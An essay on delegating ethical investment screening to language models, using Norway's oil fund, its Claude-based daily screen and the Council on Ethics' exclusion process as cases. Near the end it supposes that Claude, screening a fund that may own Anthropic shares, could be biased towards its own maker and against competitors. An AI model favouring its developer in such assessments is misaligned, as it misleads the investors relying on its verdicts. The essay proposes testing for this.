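# Delegating ethical investment screening to language models

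## What ethical screening is and which parts a language model can do

Ethical screening means checking companies against moral criteria to decide whether an investor may own them. The criteria cover what a company makes, such as cigarettes or nuclear weapons, and how it behaves, such as whether it uses forced labour, pays bribes or poisons rivers. Analysts, consultants and committees have long done this work by hand, but large investors have begun to pass parts of it to language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Norway's oil fund, for example, uses a model to check every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio.

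### Who screens, and why

An institutional investor is an organisation that invests large pools of money, mostly for other people's benefit. The OECD survey *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* divides these investors into asset owners, such as pension funds, insurers and state-owned sovereign wealth funds, and asset managers, which invest on behalf of others. In 2024 asset managers held 65% of the shares of listed companies in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom. They seldom control any one company and instead hold small stakes in many. Much of the money follows an index, a ready-made list of companies whose shares the investor buys more or less automatically, so a fund can become part-owner of a company that none of its staff has heard of.

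Ethical screening limits which investments a portfolio may hold. According to Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, the practice goes back at least a century, to religious investors who would not profit from activities their faith condemned. Today some investors screen because their clients have moral objections to some investments, some because the law forbids them to finance certain weapons, and some because they expect the excluded companies to lose money.

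PRI uses tobacco to show how an investor's motive can change the decision. An investor who looks only at each company's finances may find cigarette makers profitable and keep them. Another may drop them out of concern for the economy as a whole, because smoking burdens health systems and so hurts the rest of the portfolio. A third may drop them because smoking harms people. Whether a tobacco company is acceptable therefore depends on the motive, which should be stated in the mandate, the written rules an investor must follow. A mandate can also include two motives. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines* give the oil fund two ethical obligations: to create lasting value for present and future generations, and to avoid owning companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms.

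### Exclusions, ratings and risk-based divestment

An exclusion is a decision, under an investor's ethical rules, not to own a company. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies*, which governed the oil fund until November 2025, set the two main kinds of rule side by side. (Norway has since suspended new exclusions while it reviews the framework.)

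A product-based criterion excludes a company for what it makes. The Norwegian list includes tobacco, recreational cannabis, and weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. A mining company or power producer can also be excluded if it derives at least 30% of its income from thermal coal or extracts more than 20 million tonnes of it a year.

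A conduct-based criterion excludes a company for what it does. The fund could exclude a company if there was "an unacceptable risk" that it contributed to or was responsible for serious or systematic human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption and several other wrongs. The guidelines set no threshold for how large a risk is unacceptable. They list the probability of future violations among the factors to consider, so a company that has credibly reformed may stay in the portfolio.

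An ESG rating is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. A 2024 EU regulation defines it as an opinion or score based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. The regulation distinguishes an "ESG opinion", in which an analyst takes a direct part, from an "ESG score", which is produced by a pre-established statistical or algorithmic system without substantial input from an analyst. It also requires raters to disclose whether a rating covers the financial risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both. A company can do well on financial risk and badly on impact, or the reverse. A rating does not itself exclude any company, so an investor who screens with one has to add a cut-off. Raters also often disagree about the same company.

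Risk-based divestment and exclusion both mean selling a company's shares, but for different reasons. *What is a risk-based divestment?*, a page by the oil fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, describes risk-based divestment as an investment decision that the manager may take when a company's mismanagement of social and environmental issues threatens its long-term value. In 2018 the manager sold its shares in a steel producer with a record of safety and environmental failures, and by 2025 it put the gain from selling at 115 million kroner. If such a company improves, the fund may buy its shares again. An exclusion lasts as long as its moral grounds do, whatever it costs, and the manager estimates that ethical exclusions have taken 2.42 percentage points off the cumulative return of the fund's benchmark index since 2006. Forced labour can justify either step, so a model's rating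 of "forced labour risk: high" doesn't establish which one its user is considering.

### How a language model produces a verdict

Language models learn from data, so no programmer writes a rule about forced labour into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, repeating this across a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further towards answers that people, or other models, have marked as better. Moral leanings can enter at either stage. The investor then supplies instructions, such as the screening criterion, and documents, such as a news article. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those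 probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes temperature, the setting that controls the draw. If the next token is the verdict, and the model gives "breach" 60% and "no breach" 40%, then at temperature 1 four runs in ten produce "no breach". At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%. At zero the software should pick the likelier token every time.

In practice, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same output every time. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware effects, and notes that GPT-5, a leading model that year, did not let users set the temperature. Most models also write out some reasoning before the verdict, so a different word sampled early on can change the whole argument.

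How much this matters depends on the task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran five models on financial work at temperature zero and above. At zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Database queries stayed stable, but answers based on retrieved documents, a task closer to screening, varied between runs. Identical output is a strict standard, though, since two differently worded answers can give the same verdict. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) compared conclusions instead. It repeatedly gave three recent models the same simulated data and required yes-or-no conclusions. Two runs of the same model disagreed 12, 15 or 20% of the time, depending on the model. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), by contrast, asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about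 96% of the variation was between cases rather than between repeats.

These results are probably compatible. A small change in a numerical forecast may not matter, but a similar change can reverse a yes-or-no verdict in a borderline case. If so, a model should screen clear cases the same way nearly every time and be inconsistent mainly on borderline ones.

### Five tasks, from search to sale

Lorrin Gloves, an invented company, makes rubber gloves and employs several hundred migrant workers. A newspaper in the factory's home town reports, in the local language, that managers keep the workers' passports in a locked office. A worker without a passport cannot easily leave the job or the country, so this practice is a common warning sign of forced labour. A foreign pension fund owns 0.2% of Lorrin. The fund could give a model five tasks that lead from the article to a sale of those shares, each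 involving more of the moral decision than the one before.

The lowest level is searching for evidence, and the case for using a model is strongest here. The search has to cover the right language and the right company name, and the factory may well belong to a subsidiary that isn't called Lorrin. Norges Bank Investment Management reports that its AI tools are most valuable for smaller companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may appear only in small local-language media and commercial data vendors have little coverage. Someone still has to choose the themes, however, and a search for forced labour, corruption and fraud will not find a report about a poisoned well.

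The next step is summarising the article. Suppose it quotes three workers who cannot get their passports back, a fourth who got his back by asking, and a manager who says the office keeps the passports for safekeeping. A model could summarise it as "Glove maker accused of forced labour" or as "glove maker stores staff passports; some object". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems, and a reader can catch an invented fact by opening the article. An omission is harder to catch, because nothing in the summary prompts the reader to check.

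The third task is classifying the evidence under a criterion. For product-based criteria this is often the last difficult step, because a company that makes cigarettes is excluded without further judgment. Investors delegated this step before language models existed. *Work under the various criteria*, from the Council on Ethics, the independent body that advises on the Norwegian fund's exclusions, mentions a consultant who monitors the portfolio for such products. The facts can still be in dispute. PRI gives the example of a company whose gambling revenue is 20% of the total according to one data provider and zero according to another. Lorrin is a harder case. No product rule covers gloves, and the conduct rule covers human rights violations without mentioning passports, so the model has to connect the two. It also has to decide whether Lorrin "contributed" if a recruitment agency holds the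 passports and Lorrin only hires through it.

Then someone must judge whether the breach is serious enough. The Norwegian guidelines list factors that may count, but assign them no weights: the probability of future violations, their severity and extent, how closely the company is connected to them, and whether it is doing what can be expected of it to reduce the risk. Suppose Lorrin hands back the passports a week after the article appears, but does nothing for workers who lost months of freedom to move. Two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same file. One might give more weight to the fact that the practice has stopped, while the other might be more concerned that it stopped only after a journalist called. A model will also give a fluent answer, but where the mandate doesn't specify how to weigh the factors, the weighting behind that answer comes from training.

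Deciding to sell is the fifth task, and it does not follow from the fourth. Norges Bank Investment Management can respond to a serious risk by continuing to watch the company, talking to it, passing the information to the Council on Ethics, or considering divestment if the financial risk is significant. An owner who sells loses the chance to press for change, and the sale does not itself fix the problem. Research does not settle whether selling works. On climate, PRI cites research that found divestment lowers emissions and other research that found depriving carbon-intensive firms of capital can make them less likely to clean up. In October 2026 a Norwegian expert committee proposed splitting the fourth task from the fifth. According to the NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the Council would keep assessing the risk of serious breaches,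 but the central bank alone would choose the measure. The fifth task is the easiest for software, since a sell order is one line, but it ranks highest because somebody has to answer for the decision.

### What a first filter decides

A natural division of labour gives the model the lower tasks and people the upper ones. Norges Bank Investment Management describes a similar arrangement, in which its models flag companies that may have a problem and need review, and staff check the information before making any decision.

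Review of this kind protects Lorrin against a false accusation, but it does not catch missed cases, in which a company breaches a criterion without being flagged. If the model searched only under Lorrin's English name and missed the article, nobody at the pension fund would read it, weigh the manager's excuse or ask whether to write to the board. Lorrin would stay in the portfolio as if a committee had found the breach tolerable, even though no committee had met. An analyst who spends an hour on a false flag leaves a file behind, but a missed case leaves no record, so the fund cannot learn from its own files how many it has missed.

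The filter also needs a threshold, and setting it is a moral decision. A model told to flag "credible allegations of forced labour" has to decide whether one local newspaper is credible and whether a locked office full of passports amounts to forced labour. These are questions of classification and gravity, which the division of labour was supposed to leave to people, but the model answers them for thousands of companies before anyone reads anything. If the threshold is too low, staff get more flags than they can review, and if it is too high, the filter misses Lorrin.

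Every true flag is a gain as long as the model adds to older ways of finding things out, since nobody at the fund would otherwise have read that newspaper. This is no longer so once staff treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a company has done nothing wrong and look less hard elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI output, which here includes the lack of a flag, without enough scrutiny.

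How far an investor can delegate therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the model applies the mandate's values or its own default values, meaning the moral and political leanings it shows when its instructions do not settle the matter. The second is verdict stability, which is how consistent its verdicts are from one run to the next and when only irrelevant details of the question change. For example, a stable model would give the same verdict if the article had named the company Smith & Sons. The third is how an outsider could check the model's values and stability. Under the Norwegian guidelines, a company facing exclusion for its conduct could comment on a draft of the case against it, and Norges Bank had to publish its decision. A fund that sells Lorrin as a financial risk after a model flags it does not have to let the company comment, and Norges Bank Investment Management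 does not publish the names of companies it sells on those grounds.

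## Norway's oil fund: a model screens every new holding

Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's petroleum revenue. RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* put its holdings in February 2026 at about 7,200 companies and 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), a part of the central bank, manages the fund with about 700 employees, including lawyers and back-office staff, or about one employee for every ten companies.

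### From purchase to risk assessment

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) began to screen new holdings with a language model in 2025. *Responsible investment 2025*, published by NBIM in February 2026, gives the fullest account of the system. The model screens companies after the fund has bought their shares. On the day a company enters the equity portfolio, the model scans public information about it, including sources that commercial data vendors do not usually cover. If it finds a concern under one of several "key themes", it searches further and writes a summary that puts the concern in context. Staff receive the risk assessments the next day, judge whether the matter threatens the value of the investment, and consider what to do. NBIM gives forced labour, corruption and fraud as examples of what the tools flag, but does not list all the themes.

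The model runs the deeper search only after a hit in the broad scan, so problems the broad scan misses are not investigated further. If the scan finds only the English catalogue of Lorrin Gloves, the invented company with the locked-up passports, the model doesn't go on to check the local newspaper, and the next morning's assessment raises no concerns.

The model's check supplements an older one. Four times a year, the index provider announces which companies will join the index that the fund follows. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024*, the announcement comes four weeks ahead, and since 2021 NBIM has used that time to assess every newcomer. Other purchases may come without this notice. For example, external managers run 5% of the fund's capital and invest mainly in emerging markets and smaller companies. A check within 24 hours of purchase probably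 adds most when there is no advance notice.

NBIM doesn't name the model or its version in its account of the screen. TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the team monitoring ESG risk began using Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, in its daily work in November 2024. The version matters because default values can differ between versions, so a fund that moves to a newer one may shift its threshold for a "credible" allegation without changing its instructions.

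NBIM has since extended the screening from new holdings to existing ones. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports a talk by Oscar Hjelde, an NBIM engineer, about the "bad apples project", an agentic system, which carries out a series of steps by itself. It goes through all of the roughly 7,000 companies in the portfolio, reading vendor data, news, government filings and local media in several languages, and flags risks for analysts to investigate. NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the fund could now monitor all its companies in most of the world's languages "at any time", and that it was looking particularly at their exposure to war and conflict (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*).

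For now, people make the decisions. Fund officials said the tools still make too many mistakes to decide alone, according to a Reuters story published in full in Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). But in March 2026 Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, expected the fund to reach a stage where it would "trust that the agent can make some of the decisions" while staff monitored it. Kirkeberg was talking about investment decisions in general. If the change extended to ethical and sustainability risks, the model would take over the decision to sell, the last of the five tasks between a newspaper article and a sale.

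### Small companies and local newspapers

NBIM begins its case for the tool with the companies its staff don't have time for. In 2025 staff met 1,341 companies and discussed governance or sustainability with 815 of them, which made up 61% of the value of the share portfolio. The remaining 6,400 or so were mostly small holdings, and NBIM was never likely to speak with the management of many of them.

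Before the fund had language models, its information about those companies included a risk score by country and sector, which Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) described in its 2024 report as a first layer of analysis. The score is based on the premise that a company's main market and industry indicate the social and environmental problems it faces. Lorrin would get the same score as every other glove maker in its country, including one that lets its workers keep their passports. The local newspaper article distinguishes Lorrin from that company, and a model can read it in the original language on the day of purchase. NBIM reports that the information its tools find is often missing from both vendor alerts and the international media.

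This argument is good, and none of the other evidence undermines it. A fund learns more by screening 7,200 companies with a fallible model than by examining 800 closely and scoring the rest by country.

The model's search finds only what somebody has published. Where newspapers are afraid to report on a large local employer, the model returns a clean result even for the worst factory in town, and the company looks safer than a competitor in a country with a freer press. Staff review is of limited help in such places, because an analyst in Oslo who cannot read the language may have to check the model's summary against a machine translation.

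### The figures for 2025

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) monitors sustainability risk through four processes. For each, it publishes how many companies it analysed and how many it decided to sell or not to buy. The last column of the table comes from NBIM's report for the previous year.

| Process | What it covers | Analysed, 2025 | Sold or avoided, 2025 | Sold or avoided, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
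| Pre-screening | Companies about to join the index | 423 | 17 | 27 |
| Quarterly monitoring | Companies in the portfolio and the index | 695 | 1 | 4 |
| Daily monitoring | News of incidents and controversies | 200 | 18 | 12 |
| Thematic assessment | Markets and sectors with particular risks | 281 | 22 | 6 |
| All processes | | | 58 | 49 |

This monitoring also led NBIM to start or continue talks with 73 companies in 2025, so a sale is only one possible outcome.

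The table has no row for the language model. The four processes listed add up to 58, the total number of risk-based divestments that year, so any sale that began with a model's flag must be counted in one of the rows. The first-day screen covers only companies that enter the portfolio, and companies stopped by pre-screening normally do not. The screen therefore probably accounts for no more than 41 of the 58 decisions. It accounts for at least two, since NBIM mentions "multiple instances" of selling on its findings.

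Comparing the years does not narrow this down. Decisions to sell or avoid rose by nine between 2024 and 2025, the year in which NBIM introduced the screen. Thematic assessments, in which staff study chosen markets and sectors in more depth, account for the largest increase, from 6 to 22. Daily monitoring, where the output of a news-reading model would most naturally belong, went from 12 to 18. But such numbers also changed a good deal before the fund had the tool. In 2021, the first year of pre-screening, Tangen told a press conference that NBIM had so far assessed 442 companies and turned away nine, or 2%, the pensions magazine IPE reported. The share was 5% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. A change of themes, or a different set of companies joining the index, could easily produce a rise of nine.

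The 2024 report also gave figures for the steps between pre-screening and avoidance. Of the 533 companies NBIM pre-screened that year, it identified 123 (about one in four) as highly exposed to sustainability risks. It placed 70 on a monitoring list and avoided 27, or about one in five of the highly exposed companies. For 2025, only the number pre-screened and the number avoided are public, and neither number is public for the model's screen.

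NBIM has not published how many flags the model raised, how many were false alarms, how many cases it missed, what instructions it received, or how many of the 58 decisions started with it. Even the number of flags alone would help show how staff use the model. Suppose ten sales followed from its flags. If it raised twelve flags in the year, staff agreed with nearly all of them, which would raise the question of whether they were reviewing the model's work or just approving it. If it raised 2,000, staff rejected almost all of them and may have had only a few minutes for each. NBIM's statement that its staff always review the information before a decision would be true in both cases.

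A model instructed to look for "potential links to forced labour" will flag many more companies than one instructed to look for "credible evidence of forced labour". An outsider who does not know which phrase the fund used cannot tell whether the flags reflect the mandate's values or the model's.

The published reasons for the sales don't help much either. Human rights was the largest category, with 19 of the 58. NBIM files all 19 under exposure to markets with a significant risk of violations, and none under a company's own insufficient management of human rights. The sales over corruption, children's rights and the treatment of staff follow the same pattern. This may only reflect how NBIM keeps its records, but it means the public record describes where these companies operate, not what they did, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the sales involved a company locking away workers' passports.

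NBIM is open by the standards of its industry. The Global Pension Transparency Benchmark has named the fund the world's most transparent in responsible investing three years running, and an external auditor verifies the information on responsible investment in Norges Bank's annual report. The fund also has obvious reasons for some of its secrecy, but they don't justify withholding a count of flags and false alarms. Publishing the exact instructions could help companies avoid a flag, and naming a company before the fund has finished selling could move the price.

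### Selling before the market reacted

NBIM reports that in "multiple instances" it identified risky investments and sold them "before the broader market reacted", avoiding potential losses. It gives no other results for the screen.

The claim that the fund sold some shares before the market reacted is probably true, but it would probably be true of a worthless screen as well. If a model picked 40 new holdings at random and the fund sold them all, perhaps half would go on to lag the market in a typical year. Many would be small companies in volatile markets, and a few would fall on bad news about their accounts or factories. The fund could then choose those few as its examples, already knowing how the shares did, and truthfully say it had sold them before the market reacted.

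A fair test would compare the returns of every company whose sale began with a flag against the market's, over a period the fund fixed in advance, and do the same for flagged companies that staff chose to keep. If neither group lagged the market, the flags would carry no financial information. If both lagged equally, the flags would be useful, but the staff's choice of which companies to sell would add nothing. NBIM should have the data to do this.

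It already does something similar for risk-based divestments as a whole, and their effect has been modest. They lowered the return on the share portfolio by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, but have raised the cumulative return by 0.68 percentage points since 2012. NBIM values that gain at 12 billion kroner, about 0.06% of the fund's value of more than 21,000 billion kroner at the end of 2025.

Neither number is a good measure of how well the model works. By the end of 2024 NBIM had already made 575 of its 633 divestment decisions, so the long record mostly reflects the judgement of analysts working without the first-day screen. Divestments linked to climate change contributed 0.36 of the 0.68 points, and a decision to avoid coal does not depend on finding an article in a small newspaper. The loss in 2025 is also weak evidence about the model. NBIM accepts that a company it has sold may do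 well for some years before the risk materialises, and the steel producer it sold in 2018 did slightly outperform the market before it fell behind. That is a reasonable position for a long-term investor, but it also means that a fall in the share price a month after a sale should count for little as evidence that the sale was wise.

NBIM gives a sum of money for two individual successes, and does not say that language models played a part in either. One is the steel producer. The other is a small producer of agricultural commodities that joined the index in 2024. NBIM found signs of false accounts, tax evasion and money laundering, and the fund did not invest. The company lagged the market in 2025, which made the decision worth 52 million kroner.

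### One file, two questions

Investors can use returns to test a financial screen but not an ethical one, because a company may use forced labour profitably for decades. NBIM presents the model as a financial tool and its own divestments as financial decisions, but Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* describes the tools as flagging companies that could violate the fund's "ethics policies". The mistake is understandable, since forced labour and corruption are also ethical concerns, and NBIM can pass its findings to the Council on Ethics as well as act on them.

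Etikkrådet's *Årsmelding 2025* explains that while new exclusions are suspended, the Council passes information to Norges Bank without advising it to exclude any company. Evidence of forced labour can therefore lead to a conversation with the company or to a sale on financial grounds, but not to a new exclusion.

One danger is that evidence goes unseen because it has little financial importance. If Lorrin sells to hospitals that never ask about labour conditions, in a country that never prosecutes, the passports pose almost no threat to its profits. A ranking by financial materiality would then put Lorrin near the bottom, below a firm with a minor tax dispute, and if the Council on Ethics relied on that ranking, it would start with the tax dispute. NBIM states that it also looks for the harm companies do to people and the environment, apart from the harm to their own value. Whether the model's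 instructions include this is not public.

The financial route also treats large and small companies differently. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) describes divestment as a tool for relatively small investments, where talking to the company has failed or seems unlikely to work. A company sold this way stays in the benchmark index that the ministry uses to measure NBIM's results, so NBIM's record suffers if the shares then rise. An excluded company is removed from the benchmark, so exclusion doesn't affect NBIM's relative record, whatever it costs the fund. It therefore makes sense for NBIM to sell a tiny holding in Lorrin but keep meeting the board of a much larger company that does the same thing. This distinction is hard to defend morally, because the size of the fund's stake doesn't make the larger company's workers any freer.

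Analysts may also be tempted to relabel ethical objections as reputational risks. If the fund cannot exclude Lorrin at the time, an analyst who thinks it is wrong to own the company can still argue that it is a reputational risk, and that argument is nearly always available when the issue is forced labour. The sale then has the effect of an exclusion without the safeguards. There is no public evidence that this has happened at NBIM, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did, because the names are confidential.

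Sharing the evidence is sensible because it avoids searching the same newspapers twice. The remedy is to use the same file to answer two questions and record the answers separately: does this threaten the value of the investment, and does it breach an ethical criterion? A company could then be recorded as breaching an ethical criterion without threatening the investment's value, and someone would have to decide how to respond. Separate answers will be needed more if parliament adopts the expert committee's proposal, described in the NHH Bulletin, because the institution that sells for financial reasons would then also choose the response to ethical breaches.

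### Praising, and perhaps owning, the model's maker

In April 2026, *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the fund's supplier, was quoting Tangen in marketing on its website. Tangen called Claude indispensable, said it had fundamentally changed how NBIM worked, and credited it with saving 213,000 working hours, or about 300 for each employee. Line Aaltvedt, the fund's head of communications, admitted to the newspaper Morgenbladet that the fund had not considered Anthropic's request thoroughly enough and should have said no. Hans Petter Graver, a law professor at the University of Oslo, warned that Tangen risked disqualifying the fund in later purchases of AI services, and that the endorsement could look like a breach of the ban on unequal treatment.

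The fund admitted a procedural mistake but did not withdraw the praise, which may well be deserved. A chief executive who has publicly called a tool indispensable has a reason not to publish its screening failures, and an analyst who finds that it missed a serious case has to report this to people who know the chief executive's opinion. The benefits that NBIM has made public are savings of time and money, which do not show whether the model flags the right companies. Besides the 213,000 hours, Tangen told parliament about a productivity gain of over 20%, based on a survey in which employees reported on their own use of AI, and a 30% cut in trading costs, to which AI contributed.

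Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock exchange, so the fund can now buy them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, about $94 billion in all. It is not yet public whether the oil fund owns any. Norges Bank Investment Management's searchable list of holdings, *Oljefondets investeringer* (2026), shows what the fund held on 30 June, nearly five months before the listing.

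When the rocket company SpaceX was preparing its own listing in June, Tangen said that the fund would probably have to buy some of the shares because it stays close to the global indices, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen*. For the same reason, the fund is likely to buy Anthropic shares once the company joins its index. Other state investors already hold a stake, including Singapore's GIC, which is among Anthropic's largest investors and intends to remain one, as CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports.

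The financial conflict of interest would be slight. If the fund took 1.5% of the shares that Anthropic sold, matching its average stake in listed companies, it would hold about $1.4 billion at the offer price, less than a tenth of a percent of its $2.1 trillion. Its stake in the wider AI boom is much larger. Seven American technology companies were among its ten largest holdings at the end of 2025, and those ten made up 21.3% of its shares. Tangen warned in August that a fall in the big AI companies would hit the fund very hard, as Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reported. Still, it is hard to imagine the fund hiding a missed forced-labour case to support the price of technology shares. The fund's reliance on Claude and its chief executive's public praise seem more likely to affect its judgement than any gain on its shares.

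NBIM has a language model screen every company on its first day in the portfolio. If the fund buys shares in Anthropic and that model is still Claude, Claude would be assessing its own maker. It would also go on assessing Anthropic's competitors among the fund's other holdings. Training could have left Claude biased towards Anthropic even if nobody intended it, and the fund could check for this by giving the model the same allegation several times with only the company's name changed. Until it has done so, it could use another developer's model for Anthropic and its closest competitors, and leave the review to staff who have no part in buying AI services. Hjelde told the audience in Singapore that AI models are a commodity and that an investor's edge comes from its own data and knowledge. If so, using a second model for a handful of companies should cost the fund very little.

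## The Norwegian Council on Ethics: how people reach an exclusion

Until November 2025, Norway's oil fund excluded a company for forced labour, corruption or making nuclear weapons only after the Council on Ethics had argued the case in writing. In 2025 the council had five members (a former industrial executive, a corporate lawyer, a plant ecologist, an economist and a specialist in the law of war), a staff of nine and a budget of 20.3 million kroner. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice over that period. The council's procedure is slow but well documented, which makes it a useful standard of comparison for a model.

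### From a news report to a decision

Two commercial services monitor the portfolio for the Council, one for what companies make and one for how they behave. The staff also search databases on corruption and arms sales, take tips from organisations and individuals, and survey whole industries where they expect problems. According to the Council's annual report for 2025, the monitoring services concentrate on the large Western companies that most of their clients care about, but more than half of the fund's companies are in Asia, although these make up only 18% of the portfolio's value. The fund's manager built its language model to fill the same gap.

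Under the product-based criteria, the Council assesses every company that the monitoring identifies. Under the conduct-based criteria, there are far too many companies to assess them all, so it starts with the abuses that are most serious, most closely linked to the company, or most likely to continue. In 2025 it worked on 395 cases involving 363 companies. Of the 261 new cases that year, it closed 174 without informing Norges Bank, and eight led to a recommendation to exclude. A model instructed to flag every credible allegation would produce a list similar to the 261 new cases, but most of the Council's work is narrowing such a list to the few companies it recommends excluding.

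The Council's staff talk to experts, read open sources and sometimes hire consultants to look at a factory or a polluted river. They write to the company early with questions. Companies facing exclusion for their conduct later received a draft of the case against them. In 2025 the Council was in contact with 76 companies and met 24 of them. It asks for whistleblowing reports, action plans and risk assessments, because a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Since 2021 it has also given more weight to whether a company in a high-risk area is willing to answer.

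Some investigations end without a verdict. In 2025 the Council looked into producers of PFAS, chemicals that do not break down in nature. It could not establish which substances the companies made or in what quantities, and it found very little about producers in Asia. Since it could not tell the worse companies from the better ones, the Council dropped the investigation. A model should also be able to stop without a verdict, but instructions that require a yes or a no do not allow this.

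If the Council found the risk unacceptable, it recommended either exclusion or observation, a trial period of normally four years in which it checked whether the company improved. The board of Norges Bank then decided. According to the Norwegian government's account of the old system, the board first had to consider whether talking to the company would work better. Norges Bank published its decision together with the Council's reasons. From 2015 to 2025, the board chose a milder measure than the Council had recommended for 17 companies. It put seven under observation instead of excluding them and followed up the other ten through dialogue.

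### When a risk is unacceptable

Under the guidelines, the Council has to judge whether abuse will continue or happen again, using past abuse as evidence. In 2025 it recommended observation for a major international bank that had just paid a record fine in the United States over the laundering of drug money. A fine of that size gives a bank a strong reason to reform, but the Council thought the failings in the bank's culture would take a long time to fix.

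The harder question is usually whether the company "contributes" to a wrong that somebody else commits. Two expert committees have given the Council guidance on this, and parliament endorsed both reports. The Graver Committee, whose 2003 report was the basis for the fund's ethical guidelines, required that the wrong be reasonably foreseeable and have a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. In 2020, the Mestad Committee clarified that contributing does not mean complicity in the criminal sense, and extended the idea somewhat further into supply chains.

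The Mestad Committee also said that the threshold for exclusion should be high, and that the Council should consider both how serious the violation is and how close the company is to it. A company is close if it causes, facilitates or encourages a violation by its business partner. If the violation is particularly serious and foreseeable, a looser connection may be enough. In war cases the Council also considers how much the company's product matters to the violation, and whether the company has adapted it for use in the conflict. A firm that sells ordinary laptops to a security service is therefore less closely connected to the abuse than one that tailors surveillance software for that service.

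Nobody has turned this judgment into a formula, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Two careful councils might well disagree about a borderline case. A committee also decides each case only once, so there are no repeat decisions to show how stable its verdicts are. When a model gives different answers on different days, it is being compared with a human standard that may also vary.

### The West Bank cases of 2025

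In 2025 the Council looked for links to the West Bank and Gaza in just under 50 European companies, almost all of about 45 Middle Eastern companies and many American ones. Many of the names came from lists published by campaigns against investment in the Israeli occupation and by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Council found these lists useful. It starts from the position that the Israeli settlements in the West Bank violate international law. It recommended excluding six companies.

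Five of the six companies were Israeli banks that help finance the construction of settlements. The sixth was Caterpillar, an American company that sells bulldozers to the American authorities. The bulldozers are modified for military use, and Israeli forces then use them for what the Council on Ethics calls the widespread, illegal destruction of Palestinian property.

The Council did not recommend excluding the other companies because the guidelines, unlike the lists, require a company's connection to the violation to be both close and ongoing. Suppose one company supplied pumps to a settlement's waterworks until 2019 and has sold nothing there since. Its connection was close, because the Council has recommended excluding suppliers of critical infrastructure to the settlements, but it is no longer ongoing. Suppose another company makes biscuits that reach the settlements' shops through a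 wholesaler. Its connection is ongoing but remote. Both companies could appear on a campaign's list, and a model that matched the portfolio against the list would flag both. In some cases the Council also could not confirm the activity for which a company was listed.

The same requirements limited the scope of the separate criterion on selling weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. The Council examined several suppliers to Israel and did not recommend excluding any of them under this rule, mainly because the rule did not cover the equipment or deliveries had stopped. It did not assess several other arms makers because the fund had already excluded them.

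Caterpillar is the most difficult of the six. Its bulldozers pass through a government agency and are converted for military use before they demolish houses, so on a mechanical reading the connection is not close. The recommendation is easier to understand under the Mestad Committee's approach, because the destruction is serious and foreseeable and is carried out with the bulldozer itself. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the same argument would force the fund to sell a large American technology company. He was probably right that it could, since if a bulldozer sold through a government is close enough, a computing service sold directly to an army might be too. The two sides disagree about whether this is a fault in the argument or a reason to sell the technology company.

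The timing also raised suspicion, because Norges Bank announced the six exclusions on 25 August 2025, in the middle of an election campaign in which the fund's Israeli investments had become a major issue. *Er Oljefondet et politisk verktøy* (2025), a note from the Norwegian think tank Civita, finds no basis for claiming that politicians put direct pressure on the bank, but considers it obvious that the events in Gaza had influenced the bank. The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, insists that the Council followed the guidelines and not the public debate. The Council says it expected more caution from companies because the situation had worsened.

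This influence would also affect a model, because it processes the same news. In its plan for 2026, the Council notes that its monitoring picks up few companies with links to the world's other armed conflicts (Etikkrådet, 2026). There may be few such companies, or less information may come out about wars that Western media ignore.

### Factory visits and newspaper reports

The Council gets its best evidence by investigating companies in person. At some Indian companies, its investigators interviewed workers and reviewed documents, and found that internal migrants made up 90% of the workforce. Almost none of these migrants had a formal contract. They worked long hours and could not join a union, and many of the women faced serious harassment. The Council has generally found that companies with good guidelines do not necessarily have good conditions in their factories. A language model given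 only the guidelines would probably have rated such a company favourably.

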